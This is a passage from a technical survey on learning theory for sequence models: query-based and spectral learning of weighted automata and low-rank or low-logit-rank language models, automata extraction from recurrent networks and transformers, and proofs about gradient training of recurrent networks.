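Its rank is 2, the rank of the whole function, so the next hypothesis is correct everywhere. In general, each counterexample contains an ending on which some row is no longer a linear combination of the known rows. Adding that row and the column for that ending raises the rank by one, so a function of rank $m$ needs at most $m$ counterexamples.

This argument relies on ordinary arithmetic. Some weighted automata instead add the weights along each path and return the smallest total, and for these it is hard to prove that table-based learners ever stop. Ferreira, Batz and Silva (2026), in *SMT-Based Active Learning of Weighted Automata*, replace the table with a constraint solver. The solver first searches for a one-state automaton that fits all the answers so far, and the learner allows another state only when the solver proves that no automaton of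 the current size fits. If the procedure stops, it returns an automaton with the fewest possible states. Ferreira and colleagues prove that it stops when there are finitely many possible weights, and in their experiments it also learned several automata whose weights come from an infinite set.

A trained network does not supply counterexamples. *Distillation of Weighted Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks using a Spectral Approach* (Eyraud and Ayache, 2020) cites a proof that no algorithm can decide in general whether a finite automaton and a recurrent network are equivalent. A learner can instead test its hypothesis on random strings. If the hypothesis is right on 300 of 300 strings, then with 95% confidence its error rate on strings from the same distribution is below 1%.

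### Conditional samples

L* needs exact answers, but a source of random text returns samples. In 2023 Kakade, Krishnamurthy, Mahajan and Zhang introduced a query in which the learner chooses a history and receives one random continuation. They studied distributions of rank $m$, for which the table of probabilities $\Pr[v\mid u]$ has rank at most $m$. The table has a row for each history $u$ of a given length and a column for each continuation $v$. Every HMM with $m$ states is in this class, even if it fails the rank condition.

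Liu and Moitra (2024) write in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* that the 2023 algorithm also requires the distribution to have high "fidelity", a property that holds only in restricted cases. Their algorithm does not require this property. For sequences of length $L$ over $n$ symbols, its running time and number of queries are polynomial in $m$, $n$, $L$ and $1/\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, it returns a sampler whose distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one in total variation distance. The bound contains no singular values, so it does not get worse when states are nearly identical. The algorithm does not recover $T$ or $O$.

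The rows of the table are far too long to write down, and a particular continuation of 50 symbols will almost never appear in a sample. But the learner can estimate the continuation's probability one symbol at a time. It repeatedly queries the model for the next symbol after the history and records how often the continuation's first symbol comes up. It then adds that symbol to the history, does the same for the second symbol, and so on, and multiplies the frequencies.

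For each length, the learner looks for at most $m$ basis histories such that every other row is a linear combination of their rows, with coefficients between $-1$ and 1. Such a set, called a barycentric spanner, always exists. If the rows span an $m$-dimensional space, the $m$ histories whose rows enclose the largest volume form one, because each coefficient is then the ratio of another volume to the largest one.

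To generate a sequence, the sampler tracks the coefficients of the current history in the current basis. These coefficients give the probabilities of the next symbol. After drawing a symbol, the sampler appends it to each basis history, rescales the coefficients and expresses the extended histories in the basis for the next length. Small errors can grow by a constant factor at each change of basis, so they can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence.

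Liu and Moitra control this growth by adding a projection to every step. The sampler solves a convex problem to find the combination of basis distributions closest to its current estimate in relative entropy. Projecting onto a convex set that contains the true distribution never increases the relative entropy between the truth and the estimate, but it can increase the total variation distance. The drawback is that the sampler has to solve an optimisation problem for every symbol it generates.

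### Low rank in log probabilities

Low-rank distributions are a poor model of natural language. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, point out that the likely continuations of two different histories hardly overlap, so no row of the table of continuation probabilities is close to a combination of a few others. In a copying task, for example, a model emits 20 random bits and then repeats them, getting each one wrong with probability 1%. At the midpoint, this table has rank $2^{20}$, about a million.

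Logarithms reduce this rank to 20, because the log probability of each copied bit depends on only one bit of the history. Golowich and colleagues therefore work with centred log probabilities, or logits:

$$\Lambda(z\mid w)=\log\Pr[z\mid w]-\frac1n\sum_{z'}\log\Pr[z'\mid w].$$

The logit matrix has a row for each history $u$, a column for each pair of a future $v$ and a next token $z$, and entries $\Lambda(z\mid uv)$. The logit rank of a model is the largest rank of any such matrix.

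Low logit rank alone does not make a model easy to learn from samples. For the noisy parity source, the logit of each label is 1.1 or $-1.1$. Wherever the string of bits is cut, the logit's sign is the product of a sign that depends on the history and a sign that depends on the rest. The logit matrix at each cut therefore has rank 1, yet learning the source from random strings is believed to be intractable.

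Models of low logit rank have a recurrent form. An input-switched affine network, which Foerster and others proposed in 2017, uses a separate matrix for each input symbol. In the version that Golowich and colleagues use, the matrices can also change with time:

$$h_t=A_{x_t,t}\,h_{t-1},\qquad \Pr[x_t=z\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}]\propto\exp\big([B_t h_{t-1}]_z\big).$$

This is a linear second-order network whose outputs are logits instead of probabilities. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that a model can be written in this form with $r$ hidden dimensions if and only if its logit matrix has rank at most $r$ at every cut. The result is the counterpart of the Hankel rank theorem for weighted automata. The row of a history contains everything needed to continue it. Appending a symbol selects the part of the row whose futures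 begin with that symbol. This selection is linear, so the hidden vector can be updated with one matrix per symbol.

### Learning a model of low logit rank

The learning algorithm uses logit queries, which return the log probability of every possible next token after a chosen history. Samples alone may not contain enough information, because linear combinations of logits, including simple rescaling, can make rare tokens likely. For example, the logits $(40,0)$ and $(40,20)$ both produce the first token almost every time, so a modest sample cannot distinguish them. Dividing the logits by 40 gives that token probabilities of 0.73 and 0.62, respectively.

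As in the algorithm of Liu and Moitra, the learner chooses basis histories $u_{s,1},u_{s,2},\dots$ for each position $s$. Since it cannot compare rows on every future, it keeps a limited set of test futures for each position and adds to it as needed:

1. Draw many histories from the model, query their logits on the current test futures, and choose basis histories from them.
2. Draw new sequences from the model. At each position, express the history so far as a combination of basis histories that fits the test futures.
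3. Check whether the combinations also give the right logits on other parts of these sequences. If one fails, add the future that exposed the error to the test set and start again.
4. Stop when every check passes.

The procedure must end because each failure reveals a direction that the earlier test futures barely covered. In an $r$-dimensional space, this can happen only about $r$ times at each position, up to logarithmic factors.

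In step 2, the learner also has to keep the coefficients from growing. If it updated them from one position to the next, each could grow at every step by a factor of about the number of basis histories. With ten basis histories and 20 steps, the bound on the coefficients would be of order $10^{20}$. Liu and Moitra's projection doesn't help because turning combined logits into probabilities makes the problem non-convex.

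Golowich and colleagues instead solve for the coefficients at all positions at once. If $\Lambda(u,v)$ now stands for the logit of the last token of $v$ after everything before it, the conditions are

$$\sum_i c_{s+1,i}\,\Lambda(u_{s+1,i},v)=\sum_i c_{s,i}\,\Lambda(u_{s,i}\,y_s,v),\qquad |c_{s,i}|\le2,$$

for every position $s$ so far and every test future $v$, where $y_s$ is the token at position $s$. This is a linear program, and a standard solver can find a solution quickly. A solution exists with high probability, because the true history at each position is a combination of the basis histories with coefficients of at most 2.

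At each position, the sampler likewise solves the linear program for the tokens generated so far, combines the basis histories' logits for the next token, converts the result into probabilities and draws a token. It makes no further queries to the original model. Learning is improper, because the sampler need not be an input-switched network of rank $r$.

If the model has logit rank exactly $r$, the number of queries is of order

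$$\frac{L^{13}\,r^4\,n}{\varepsilon^4}$$

for total variation error $\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. For 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, $r=500$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about $5\times10^{36}$.

Some commercial interfaces return sampled tokens but no logits. The learner can then estimate the logits from repeated samples, with an overhead that grows as $e^{2\lambda}$ if the logits lie between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. The overhead becomes polynomial if the interface lets the user raise the sampling temperature, which brings the probabilities closer together. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether ordinary conditional samples are enough in general. A sufficiently accurate algorithm that uses only such samples would also learn threshold functions of sparse polynomials from queries, which also appears to be an open problem.

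### Whether the theorem covers real language models

Golowich and colleagues present their theorem as the first complete guarantee for learning a class of models that could realistically describe today's language models. No real model has exactly low logit rank, so they extend the theorem to models whose logit matrices are close to low rank on average. Each query their algorithm makes consists of the beginning of one sampled sequence, one arbitrary token, and a later part of another sampled sequence, so the approximation only has to hold on average over such combinations. Liu and Moitra's algorithm lacks this robustness because it may query sequences that are exponentially rare under the model.

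To test the assumption, Golowich and colleagues used OLMo2-1b, a small open language model, to generate 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures, each 1 to 20 tokens long. They approximated the logit matrix with matrices of rank $r$ from 5 to 500. The average absolute error per entry fell roughly as $r^{-0.1}$, and the curve was nearly the same when they used only a half or a quarter of the entries. This suggests that the curve would stay similar for much larger matrices.

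The error falls very slowly, however, since halving it takes about 1,000 times the rank. The theorem requires the average error to be below

$$\frac{\varepsilon^9}{L^{31}\,r^{9.5}\,n^4},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Doubling $r$ reduces the measured error by about 7% but divides the permitted error by about 700, so raising the rank makes the condition harder to satisfy. For the 20-token example above, the permitted error is about $10^{-95}$. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for OLMo2-1b, or for any language model whose error falls at a similar rate.

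Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They say the permitted error must shrink polynomially as the length and vocabulary grow, but they don't know whether it must also shrink as the rank grows. Removing the factor $r^{9.5}$ would at least allow a higher rank to help.

Their earlier paper gives separate evidence that the logit matrix is compressible. For OLMo-7b, the $i$-th singular value falls roughly as $i^{-0.536}$. When the exponent is above 1/2, the squares of the singular values have a finite sum, so a fixed rank can account for any chosen share of that sum, however large the matrix grows. Most of the trained models they tested had exponents slightly above 1/2. An untrained OLMo-1b had an exponent of 0.374, so the structure comes from training.

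But a fixed rank can still be very large. If the law for OLMo-7b held exactly in an infinite matrix, the largest 9,000 or so singular values would account for half of the sum of squares, and reaching 90% would require about $4\times10^{13}$ of them.

Combining histories nevertheless works better than one would expect from these figures. Golowich and colleagues expressed each of 50 Wikipedia passages as a combination of other passages, then generated 15-token continuations from the other passages' combined logits. The resulting next-token probabilities were closer to the full model's than those from an earlier training checkpoint or from the same model with a shortened context. They had to query the target passages to find the coefficients, so the experiment tests the linear structure but not the learning theorem.

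In the December paper, Golowich and colleagues also ran a simplified version of the learning algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories. The learned model, of rank 4,000, produced readable openings with some odd phrasing, such as a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper". The paper gives sample text from this model but doesn't measure its distance from the original. The learned model also may not be compact, because an input-switched network with 4,000 hidden dimensions needs up to 16 million numbers for each token's matrix, about twice the number of parameters in TinyStories-8M.

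### Automata from recurrent networks

A simpler approach is to query a trained network and apply the spectral algorithm for weighted automata. Eyraud and Ayache generate strings with a recurrent network and use their prefixes and suffixes as the rows and columns of a matrix. They fill each cell with the probability that the network assigns to the string formed by joining its prefix and suffix. A truncated singular value decomposition of this matrix then gives the automaton. The method needs no training data and no access to the network's hidden states.

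They tested it on 62 problems from two competitions. Random automata or HMMs had generated the data for 48 of them. The other 14 included natural language, software and biological sequences. For most problems, the best automaton and the network disagreed on the most likely next symbol less than 20% of the time.

When the network generated the strings for the rows and columns, the average disagreement on the 48 artificial problems was 26%, compared with 34% when the symbols were drawn uniformly at random. Larger blocks generally helped, but with 3,000 rows and columns the computation finished on only three of the 14 other problems.

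Eyraud and Ayache also compared the automata with $n$-gram models, which predict the next symbol from a fixed number of previous ones. They trained these models on more than 10 million symbols generated by the network. The automata were slightly better on most of the artificial problems but clearly worse on six. On the other 14 problems, $n$-grams were generally better, especially with large vocabularies.

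The best automata had about 175 states on average, which means each symbol's matrix had about 30,600 entries. The network's recurrent layers had about 2 million parameters, so an automaton of this size has fewer only if its alphabet has at most 65 symbols.

Eyraud and Ayache measure agreement but prove no error bound for the extracted automata, and they don't verify that the networks meet the spectral algorithm's conditions for exact recovery. Encouragingly, the singular values fell by several orders of magnitude and then levelled off. On the artificial problems, the number of large singular values was often close to the number of states in the original machine.

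### Automata from transformers

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues proposed a two-stage conversion for one-layer transformers in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (October 2026). Such a transformer computes a weighted average over the tokens it has read. Each token's weight depends on that token and on the last token, which enters through a vector called the query. They first rewrite this average as a recurrent network that keeps a running average and the logarithm of the total weight, then apply the spectral algorithm to the network's values.

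The recurrent network in the first stage uses the last token's query vector from the start, so the last token must be known in advance. Keeping a separate running average for each possible last token fixes this. The output formula also divides by the total weight, although the running average has already been divided by it. Neither problem affects the second stage, which can query the transformer directly for the values of whole strings.

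Even a very simple attention layer can compute a function that no weighted automaton computes exactly. If all the attention weights are equal, the layer can compute the fraction of *a*'s in a string. For a string of $i$ *a*'s followed by $j$ *b*'s, this fraction is $i/(i+j)$. The matrix with these entries has infinite rank, so a weighted automaton can only approximate the transformer.

Agarwal and colleagues state a bound that separates the sources of error. They take all strings of length up to $\theta$ as both rows and columns. If the best approximation of rank $r$ differs from this block by at most $\eta$, measured by the largest singular value of the difference, the error on each string of length up to $\theta$ should be at most $\eta$ times a polynomial in $\theta$, $n$ and $r$. For a target distribution that the transformer itself approximates, the total error should be at most

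$$\epsilon+\gamma+2\delta,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the transformer's error, $\gamma$ is the total difference between automaton and transformer on strings of length up to $\theta$, and $\delta$ is the probability of longer strings.

The proofs are only sketches, and both bounds need an extra condition. For example, with a one-letter alphabet and $\theta=1$, a function can have values 1, 1, 1 and 5 on strings of length 0 to 3. The block then has rank 1, so $\eta=0$ for $r=1$, and by the theorem the result should be exact up to length 1. But the algorithm also uses the value 5, and it returns an automaton with value 2 instead of 1 on the string of length 1. To rule this out, the block must have the same rank as the full Hankel matrix, or a similar condition must hold approximately. The bound on the total error also assumes that the automaton's values on long strings are small. Setting them to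 zero would ensure this.

Even with truncation, the calculation is large because the number of rows grows exponentially with $\theta$. With two symbols, $\theta=10$ gives 2,047 rows and about 4 million cells, and $\theta=20$ gives about 2 million rows and 4 trillion cells. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even $\theta=2$ gives about $10^{20}$ cells, and nearly all sentences are longer than two tokens, so they count towards $\delta$. Agarwal and colleagues have not run the method on a real transformer. Eyraud and Ayache avoid the exponential growth by using a few thousand strings that the network is likely to produce, but the stated bounds do not apply to such a selection.

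## What is proved about gradient training

Practitioners train most recurrent models by gradient descent, which has fewer guarantees than the moment methods. One obstacle is repeated multiplication by the same weights, which can make gradients vanish or explode over long sequences.

The loss is also non-convex. Reversing the signs of a linear network's input and output weights leaves its outputs unchanged, but averaging the original and reversed weights gives a network that always outputs zero. If the loss were convex, the average of two perfect solutions would be perfect too.

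A convergence proof may show only that the gradient tends to zero, which can also happen at a poor solution. Guaranteeing a good solution requires stronger assumptions. *Convergence Analysis of Real-time Recurrent Learning (RTRL)* (2025) proves that the gradient tends to zero from any starting weights. RTRL carries derivatives forward in time instead of unrolling the network.

### Linear dynamical systems

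Hardt, Ma and Recht (2016), in *Gradient Descent Learns Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each example, can learn a linear system to nearly optimal accuracy. Their main result covers systems with one input and one output. They write $A$ in a standard form whose only unknowns are the coefficients of its characteristic polynomial,

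$$p(z)=z^m+a_1z^{m-1}+\dots+a_m.$$

The proof assumes that at every complex $z$ with $|z|=1$, the real part of $p(z)/z^m$ is larger than the absolute value of its imaginary part, so these values lie within 45 degrees of the positive real axis. This condition implies that the system is stable, and the coefficients that satisfy it form a convex set. After each update, the algorithm moves its estimate back into a slightly smaller convex set, which must contain the true system.

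The wedge makes the gradient informative. For independent inputs with unit variance, the expected loss depends mainly on the squared errors in the responses $CA^kB$. A Fourier transform turns the responses into a function $G(z)=s(z)/p(z)$ on the unit circle, where the coefficients of $s$ are the entries of $C$. The loss becomes an integral of $|\hat G(z)-G(z)|^2$ over the circle. If $\theta$ holds the true coefficients of $p$ and $s$ and $\hat\theta$ the estimated ones, the term $g_z$ for each $z$ satisfies

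$$\nabla g_z(\hat\theta)\cdot(\hat\theta-\theta)=2\,\mathrm{Re}\!\left[\frac{p(z)}{\hat p(z)}\right]\big|\hat G(z)-G(z)\big|^2.$$

Both $p(z)/z^m$ and $\hat p(z)/z^m$ lie in the wedge, so the angle between them is less than 90 degrees and their ratio has a positive real part. A small enough gradient descent step therefore brings the estimate closer to the truth from anywhere in the set. Hardt and colleagues call this property weak quasi-convexity.

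The argument can fail without the condition. Suppose the true system has two eigenvalues equal to 0.9 and both estimated eigenvalues are $-0.9$. At $z=i$ the real part of the ratio is $-0.98$, so that term moves the estimate away from the true system.

With $N$ sequences of length $L$ and output noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared prediction error exceeds the best possible by at most a term of order

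$$\sqrt{\frac{m^5+\sigma^2m^3}{NL}},$$

times factors that grow as the permitted eigenvalues approach 1. The algorithm doesn't know the initial hidden state, so it ignores errors in the first quarter of each sequence, by which time the effect of that state has faded. Because every system in the set is stable, a similar bound holds on sequences longer than the training ones.

### What extra hidden dimensions add

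The wedge condition excludes many stable systems, including the one-dimensional system with $A=0.9$. Hardt and colleagues showed that a larger model can avoid most of this restriction. Multiplying $p$ and $s$ by the same polynomial leaves $G$ unchanged but gives a model with a different $p$ and more hidden dimensions.

The responses of the system with $A=0.9$ are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on. Each one is 0.656 times the response four steps earlier. A model with four hidden dimensions can store the first four responses and apply this rule, and its polynomial, $z^4-0.656$, satisfies the condition. For the system with two eigenvalues of 0.9, 24 dimensions are enough. The learner only needs to train a larger model, without finding the multiplying polynomial. With enough dimensions, the model is nearly a plain list of responses, which linear regression could estimate directly.

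The larger model needs more data under the proven bound, since going from 2 to 24 dimensions multiplies $m^5$ by about 250,000. The guarantee covers only predictions, because very different systems can respond almost identically. For example, multiplying $G$ by $(z^{100}-0.8^{100})/(z^{100}-0.9^{100})$ adds 100 hidden dimensions but changes $G$ by about 0.003% on the unit circle.

Reyhanian and Haupt (2021) point out in *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent Learns Linear Dynamical Systems from A Single Trajectory* that the wedge condition gets harder to satisfy as $m$ grows. They use SGD to regress outputs on recent inputs, then solve linear equations for the system's matrices in a standard form. The regression is convex, so for stable systems with Gaussian inputs, SGD approaches its solution at a geometric rate. But this is the strategy of the moment methods with SGD used for the regression,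 and it gives little insight into training recurrent weights directly.

*Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (2026) also replaces the recurrence, using a two-layer linear model of past inputs and outputs. With high probability, every local minimum of the model's loss is global and every saddle point has a downhill direction. For unconstrained problems, these properties are enough to show that slightly randomised gradient descent converges to a global minimum. This training problem has constraints, and the paper leaves convergence open.

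Learning is also easier when the hidden state is visible, because each prediction then uses the weights only once. *Non-asymptotic and Accurate Learning of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Sattar and Oymak, 2020) studies systems $h_{t+1}=\phi(\Theta h_t)+z_t+w_t$, where $z_t$ is a random input and $w_t$ is noise. If the system is stable and the slope of $\phi$ is always above some positive constant, gradient descent approaches the true weights at a geometric rate, up to an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the trajectory length. The slope condition excludes the hyperbolic tangent, whose slope approaches zero for large inputs, and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), whose slope is zero for negative inputs, though Sattar and Oymak expect the result to extend to ReLU.

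### Wide networks near their random start

Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *Can SGD Learn Recurrent Neural Networks with Provable Generalization?*, gave what they believe is the first proof that a nonlinear recurrent network can efficiently learn a non-trivial class of functions. Their network is

$$h_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wh_{t-1}+Ax_t),\qquad y_t=Bh_t,$$

with random starting weights and $m$ hidden units. SGD changes only $W$. Each coordinate of the target output at position $j$ has the form

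$$\sum_{i<j}\sum_{r=1}^{k}\Phi_{ijr}(w_{ijr}^\top x_i),$$

where the functions $\Phi_{ijr}$ are smooth and may be different for every pair of positions. This class includes any sum of smooth two-layer networks applied separately to the earlier inputs. The recurrent network can treat the same word differently at different positions, even though it applies the same $W$, because its hidden state also differs.

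The theorem allows any distribution of sequences with inputs of fixed length. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the expected loss on new sequences, averaged over the training steps, is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class. The required width is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and a complexity measure $C$, and the number of samples is polynomial in the same quantities and $\log m$. For polynomials of fixed degree, $C$ grows polynomially with the sequence length $L$. For sigmoid, sine and hyperbolic tangent functions, it grows as $L^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$, so reducing $\varepsilon$ tenfold multiplies the bound by a fixed power of $L$.

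These bounds are far from practical. The definition of $C$ contains a constant for which Allen-Zhu and Li give 10,000 as an example value. With that value, $C$ is at least $10^{10}$ for quadratic functions and sequences of length 100. The number of training steps contains $C^2$, which is then at least $10^{20}$.

The proof relies on the weights staying close to their random start. In a wide network, many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose the output is the sum of 10,000 units divided by 100, and each unit has one weight with an input of size 1. If every weight moves by 0.01 in the direction that raises the output and the activations have slope 1, the output rises by 1. The curvature of the activations alters this by at most 0.005 if their second derivative is at most 1. The output is therefore almost linear in the weight changes, so a convex loss stays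 nearly convex and training resembles linear regression on random features. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this approximation for recurrent networks and construct a weight change that produces the target.

A fixed kernel, which measures the similarity between two inputs, describes gradient training as the network's width tends to infinity. *The Recurrent Neural Tangent Kernel* (Alemohammad, Wang and colleagues, 2020) derived this kernel for recurrent networks and showed that it can compare sequences of different lengths.

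*On the Provable Generalization of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2021) removed a normalisation condition and extended the class of learnable functions to those that combine several inputs before applying a nonlinearity. The number of training iterations and samples needed to learn these functions is almost polynomial in $L$ if the combined inputs are few or close together in the sequence.

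The required width has also fallen. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2024) proves a width bound that grows only logarithmically with the number of training sequences, whereas earlier bounds were polynomials with exponents as large as 100. For 100-step sequences and a failure probability of 0.05, going from a thousand to a million sequences increases the logarithm by about half. The paper's projected version of gradient descent keeps each weight within a distance of order $1/\sqrt m$ of its initial value.

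However, the theorem bounds only the training error. It covers only targets that infinitely wide random networks can represent, and it assumes that each hidden unit feeds back only to itself. With hyperbolic tangent activations, the bound on the required resources is polynomial in $L$ if the recurrent weights stay below 1 in absolute value. Otherwise it is exponential.

### What changes when the recurrent weights move

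Near its random start, a network keeps almost the same dynamics and can use only the memory they provide. Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, calculated this limit exactly for a very wide linear network. The task is to add up a random input while forgetting it at rate $c_*$, and time is measured so that an unconnected neuron forgets at rate 1. If the random starting weights have scale $\sigma<1$, the network can learn the task without appreciably moving them exactly when

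$$1-\sigma<c_*<1+\sigma.$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, its memory can therefore last at most about two units of time. A memory of ten units ($c_*=0.1$) needs either $\sigma>0.9$ or a substantial change in the recurrent weights.

If all the weights start small, they do change. The input and output weights first line up in one direction of the hidden space. One eigenvalue of the recurrent matrix then separates from the others and moves towards $1-c_*$, the value that gives the right memory. Bordelon and colleagues reduce this later phase to gradient descent on

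$$\mathcal L(u,c)=\frac{u^4}{2c}-\frac{2u^2}{c+c_*}+\frac1{2c_*},$$

where $u$ is the size of the input and output weights and $c$ is the current forgetting rate. The loss is zero at $u=1$ and $c=c_*$, and this solution is stable. It can stay nearly flat for a long time before dropping suddenly.

This analysis shows how gradient descent can create a long memory, which the near-initialisation theorems cannot explain. But it assumes unlimited data, infinitely small training steps and inputs that are independent over time. It also approximates the early phase, so it does not give a finite-sample guarantee. For tasks with several time scales, the separated eigenvalues collide and split in ways that Bordelon and colleagues could simulate but not analyse.

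Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, added noise to the hidden state. For a direction with noise variance $s$, the weights initially grow at the rate

$$-\Big(\kappa+\frac s4\Big)+\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{16}+\frac1{(1+c_*)^2}},$$

where $\kappa$ is the strength of a penalty on large input and output weights. For $c_*=0.2$ and $\kappa=0.5$, this is 0.33 without noise and $-0.20$ for $s=4$. In the noisy case small weights shrink to zero and the network learns nothing. Since the growth is exponential, learning also favours the least noisy directions.

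Training can also make the dynamics unstable. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) studies a linear network trained to recall a stimulus after a delay. Starting from small weights, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest weights if training keeps the recurrent matrix stable. Without that constraint, the weights align as they do in that solution, but the matrix becomes unstable.

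### Perfect training loss and longer sequences

Reaching a global minimum of the training loss does not guarantee good predictions on longer sequences. Suppose the training sequences determine only the first two responses of a system, 1 and 0.9. Two linear networks, each with two hidden dimensions, can match these responses and have the same training loss, even though one continues them with 0.81 and 0.729 and the other with 1.8, 3.6 and further doublings.

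*Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026) proved a general version of this. If the number of hidden dimensions is at least the number of outputs times the training length, then for every possible characteristic polynomial, some global minimum has a recurrent matrix with that polynomial. With sufficiently varied data, all global minima produce the same outputs at the training lengths, but their outputs can differ greatly at longer lengths. Hardt and colleagues avoid this problem even in their larger models, because their algorithm keeps every estimate in a set of stable systems.

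Kamber and Parhi then trained linear networks with 128 hidden units on sequences of 4, 8 or 16 steps and tested them on sequences of 10,000 steps. Training with sufficiently large learning rates led to global minima that gave worse predictions on the long sequences. The recurrent matrices of these solutions tended to have larger eigenvalues. These results are experimental, and Kamber and Parhi offer only a hypothesis to explain them.

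### Gates, state-space layers and long time spans

A gate controls how much of the hidden state a network keeps at each step. Livi (2026), in *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied how gates limit the delays that training can detect. Let $f(\ell)$ measure how strongly an input from $\ell$ steps earlier affects the weight updates. The number of sequences needed to distinguish this effect from noise grows as

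$$f(\ell)^{-\alpha/(\alpha-1)},$$

where $\alpha$ describes the noise. It is 2 for Gaussian noise and smaller when extreme values are more common.

With Gaussian noise, if $f$ shrinks by 10% per step, ten times as much data extends the learnable span by 11 steps. If $f$ falls as $1/\ell$, the same increase multiplies the span by 3.2. If $f$ falls only logarithmically, the span grows exponentially with the amount of data. For $\alpha=1.5$, ten times as much data adds only 7 steps when $f$ shrinks by 10% per step, and multiplies the span by 2.2 when $f$ falls as $1/\ell$.

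Gates that give units different memory lengths can slow the decay of $f$, and so can help more than extra data. The optimiser also affects $f$, since methods such as Adam give each weight its own step size. Livi's theory concerns whether the gradient contains a detectable signal. Even with such a signal, training may end at a poor solution.

Guan, Kubota and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Determines Learning Direction*, reached a related conclusion for state-space layers. The gradient of the output weights depends on the target only through its average product with the hidden state. If the target is an old input that the state no longer reflects, this average is zero and the target has no effect on the update. Memory summed over all delays cannot exceed the number of hidden dimensions, so a longer memory must be less accurate. They recommend starting training with the longest possible memory,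 because the target can affect the update even when the state retains only a faint trace of the input.

Their analysis holds the recurrent matrix fixed, so it does not rule out that training could lengthen the memory. In their experiments on long-sequence tasks, though, lengthening it was difficult. Models that kept their initial recurrent weights converged faster than models that trained them, with similar or better accuracy.

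*A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (Shandirasegaran and Zhang, 2026) also proves that gradient descent can reach a good solution in a model with gates, here a simplified one-layer Mamba block followed by a small feed-forward network. The paper bounds the training time and the number of examples needed for accurate classification, and both bounds improve as the relevant signal gets stronger relative to the noise. Gradient descent aligns the gate with the features that determine the class and ignores the others. This explains how gating can select useful inputs, but the model studied is much simpler than a full language model.

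### Comparison with moment methods

The table compares the algorithm of Hsu and colleagues for HMMs with the two main gradient theorems.

| | Spectral learning of HMMs | Gradient descent on linear systems | Gradient descent on wide networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Independent sequences from an HMM that meets the rank condition | Independent inputs, with outputs from a suitable stable system | Independent labelled sequences from any distribution, compared with the best function in a smooth additive class |
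| Model size | The true number of states | The true dimension, or more to relax the wedge condition | Polynomial in $C$ and $1/\varepsilon$, usually enormous |
| Output | Operators that predict, in an unknown basis | A linear system with small prediction error | A large network with small prediction error |
| Computation | Counting and one matrix decomposition | One update and one projection per sequence | A polynomial number of updates, with very large bounds |

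For linear systems, moment methods have stronger guarantees. Bakshi and colleagues allow eigenvalues of absolute value 1 and recover the matrices up to a change of basis. The bound of Hardt and colleagues covers only predictions and becomes infinite as eigenvalues approach 1. SGD can process one sequence at a time and discard it, which is a practical advantage.

For nonlinear networks, neither approach has clearly stronger guarantees. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem covers ReLU networks and, unlike Sedghi and Anandkumar's moment method, does not require a known input density or a polynomial activation. But its targets are sums of separate functions of earlier inputs, so the effect of one input cannot depend on the inputs before it. None of these theorems shows that gradient descent can learn an arbitrary small recurrent network from its outputs.

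If the usual cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient algorithm can learn recurrent networks in every case, because small recurrent networks can simulate finite automata, which are hard to learn under those assumptions. This limit also applies to gradient descent, so its success on speech and text reflects the structure of those data and tasks.

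## Testing, repairing and refining a spectral estimate

A spectral algorithm returns a model whether or not the data satisfy its assumptions, and it has no training curve to reveal a problem. Two checks are worth running first. One compares the model's predictions on held-out sequences with those of a simple baseline, such as predicting each symbol from how often it follows the one before it. The other runs the same code on data generated from a known model of similar size, to see whether the error falls as the sample grows.

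Mattfeld ran the second check on two spectral methods that recover $T$ and $O$, using 100 data sets at each sample size from 1,000 to 100,000 triples. For HMMs with two states, the squared error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the sample size, as expected from sampling noise. For HMMs with three states and eight or ten symbols, the error in $O$ did not fall for either method, and one method's error in $T$ grew. Sampling noise cannot explain these results, and Mattfeld suspects unstable matrix inversions and estimates outside the range from 0 to 1.

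### Negative and unnormalised probabilities

Spectral methods can return impossible probabilities because they search the larger class of weighted automata. According to *PAC learning of Probabilistic Automaton based on the Method of Moments*, searching this larger class makes the method of moments applicable.

Suppose the model predicts probabilities of 0.70, 0.35 and $-0.05$ for three symbols. Setting the negative value to zero and rescaling gives 0.667, 0.333 and 0. Projecting onto the nearest valid distribution gives 0.675, 0.325 and 0.

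Clipping, which replaces negative estimates with zero, keeps the guarantee of Hsu and colleagues for whole strings. True probabilities are never negative, so clipping moves each negative estimate closer to the truth. If the total error was at most $\varepsilon$, the clipped values sum to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and rescaling them to sum to 1 adds at most another $\varepsilon$. Rescaling the next-symbol probabilities requires a sum of only $n$ terms, but for strings of length $t$ the sum has $n^t$ terms, so rescaling string probabilities is practical only for short strings.

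If a symbol's predicted probability is clipped to zero and the symbol then appears, the logarithmic loss is infinite. Mixing 99% of the prediction with 1% of a uniform distribution avoids this and adds at most 0.02 to the total error.

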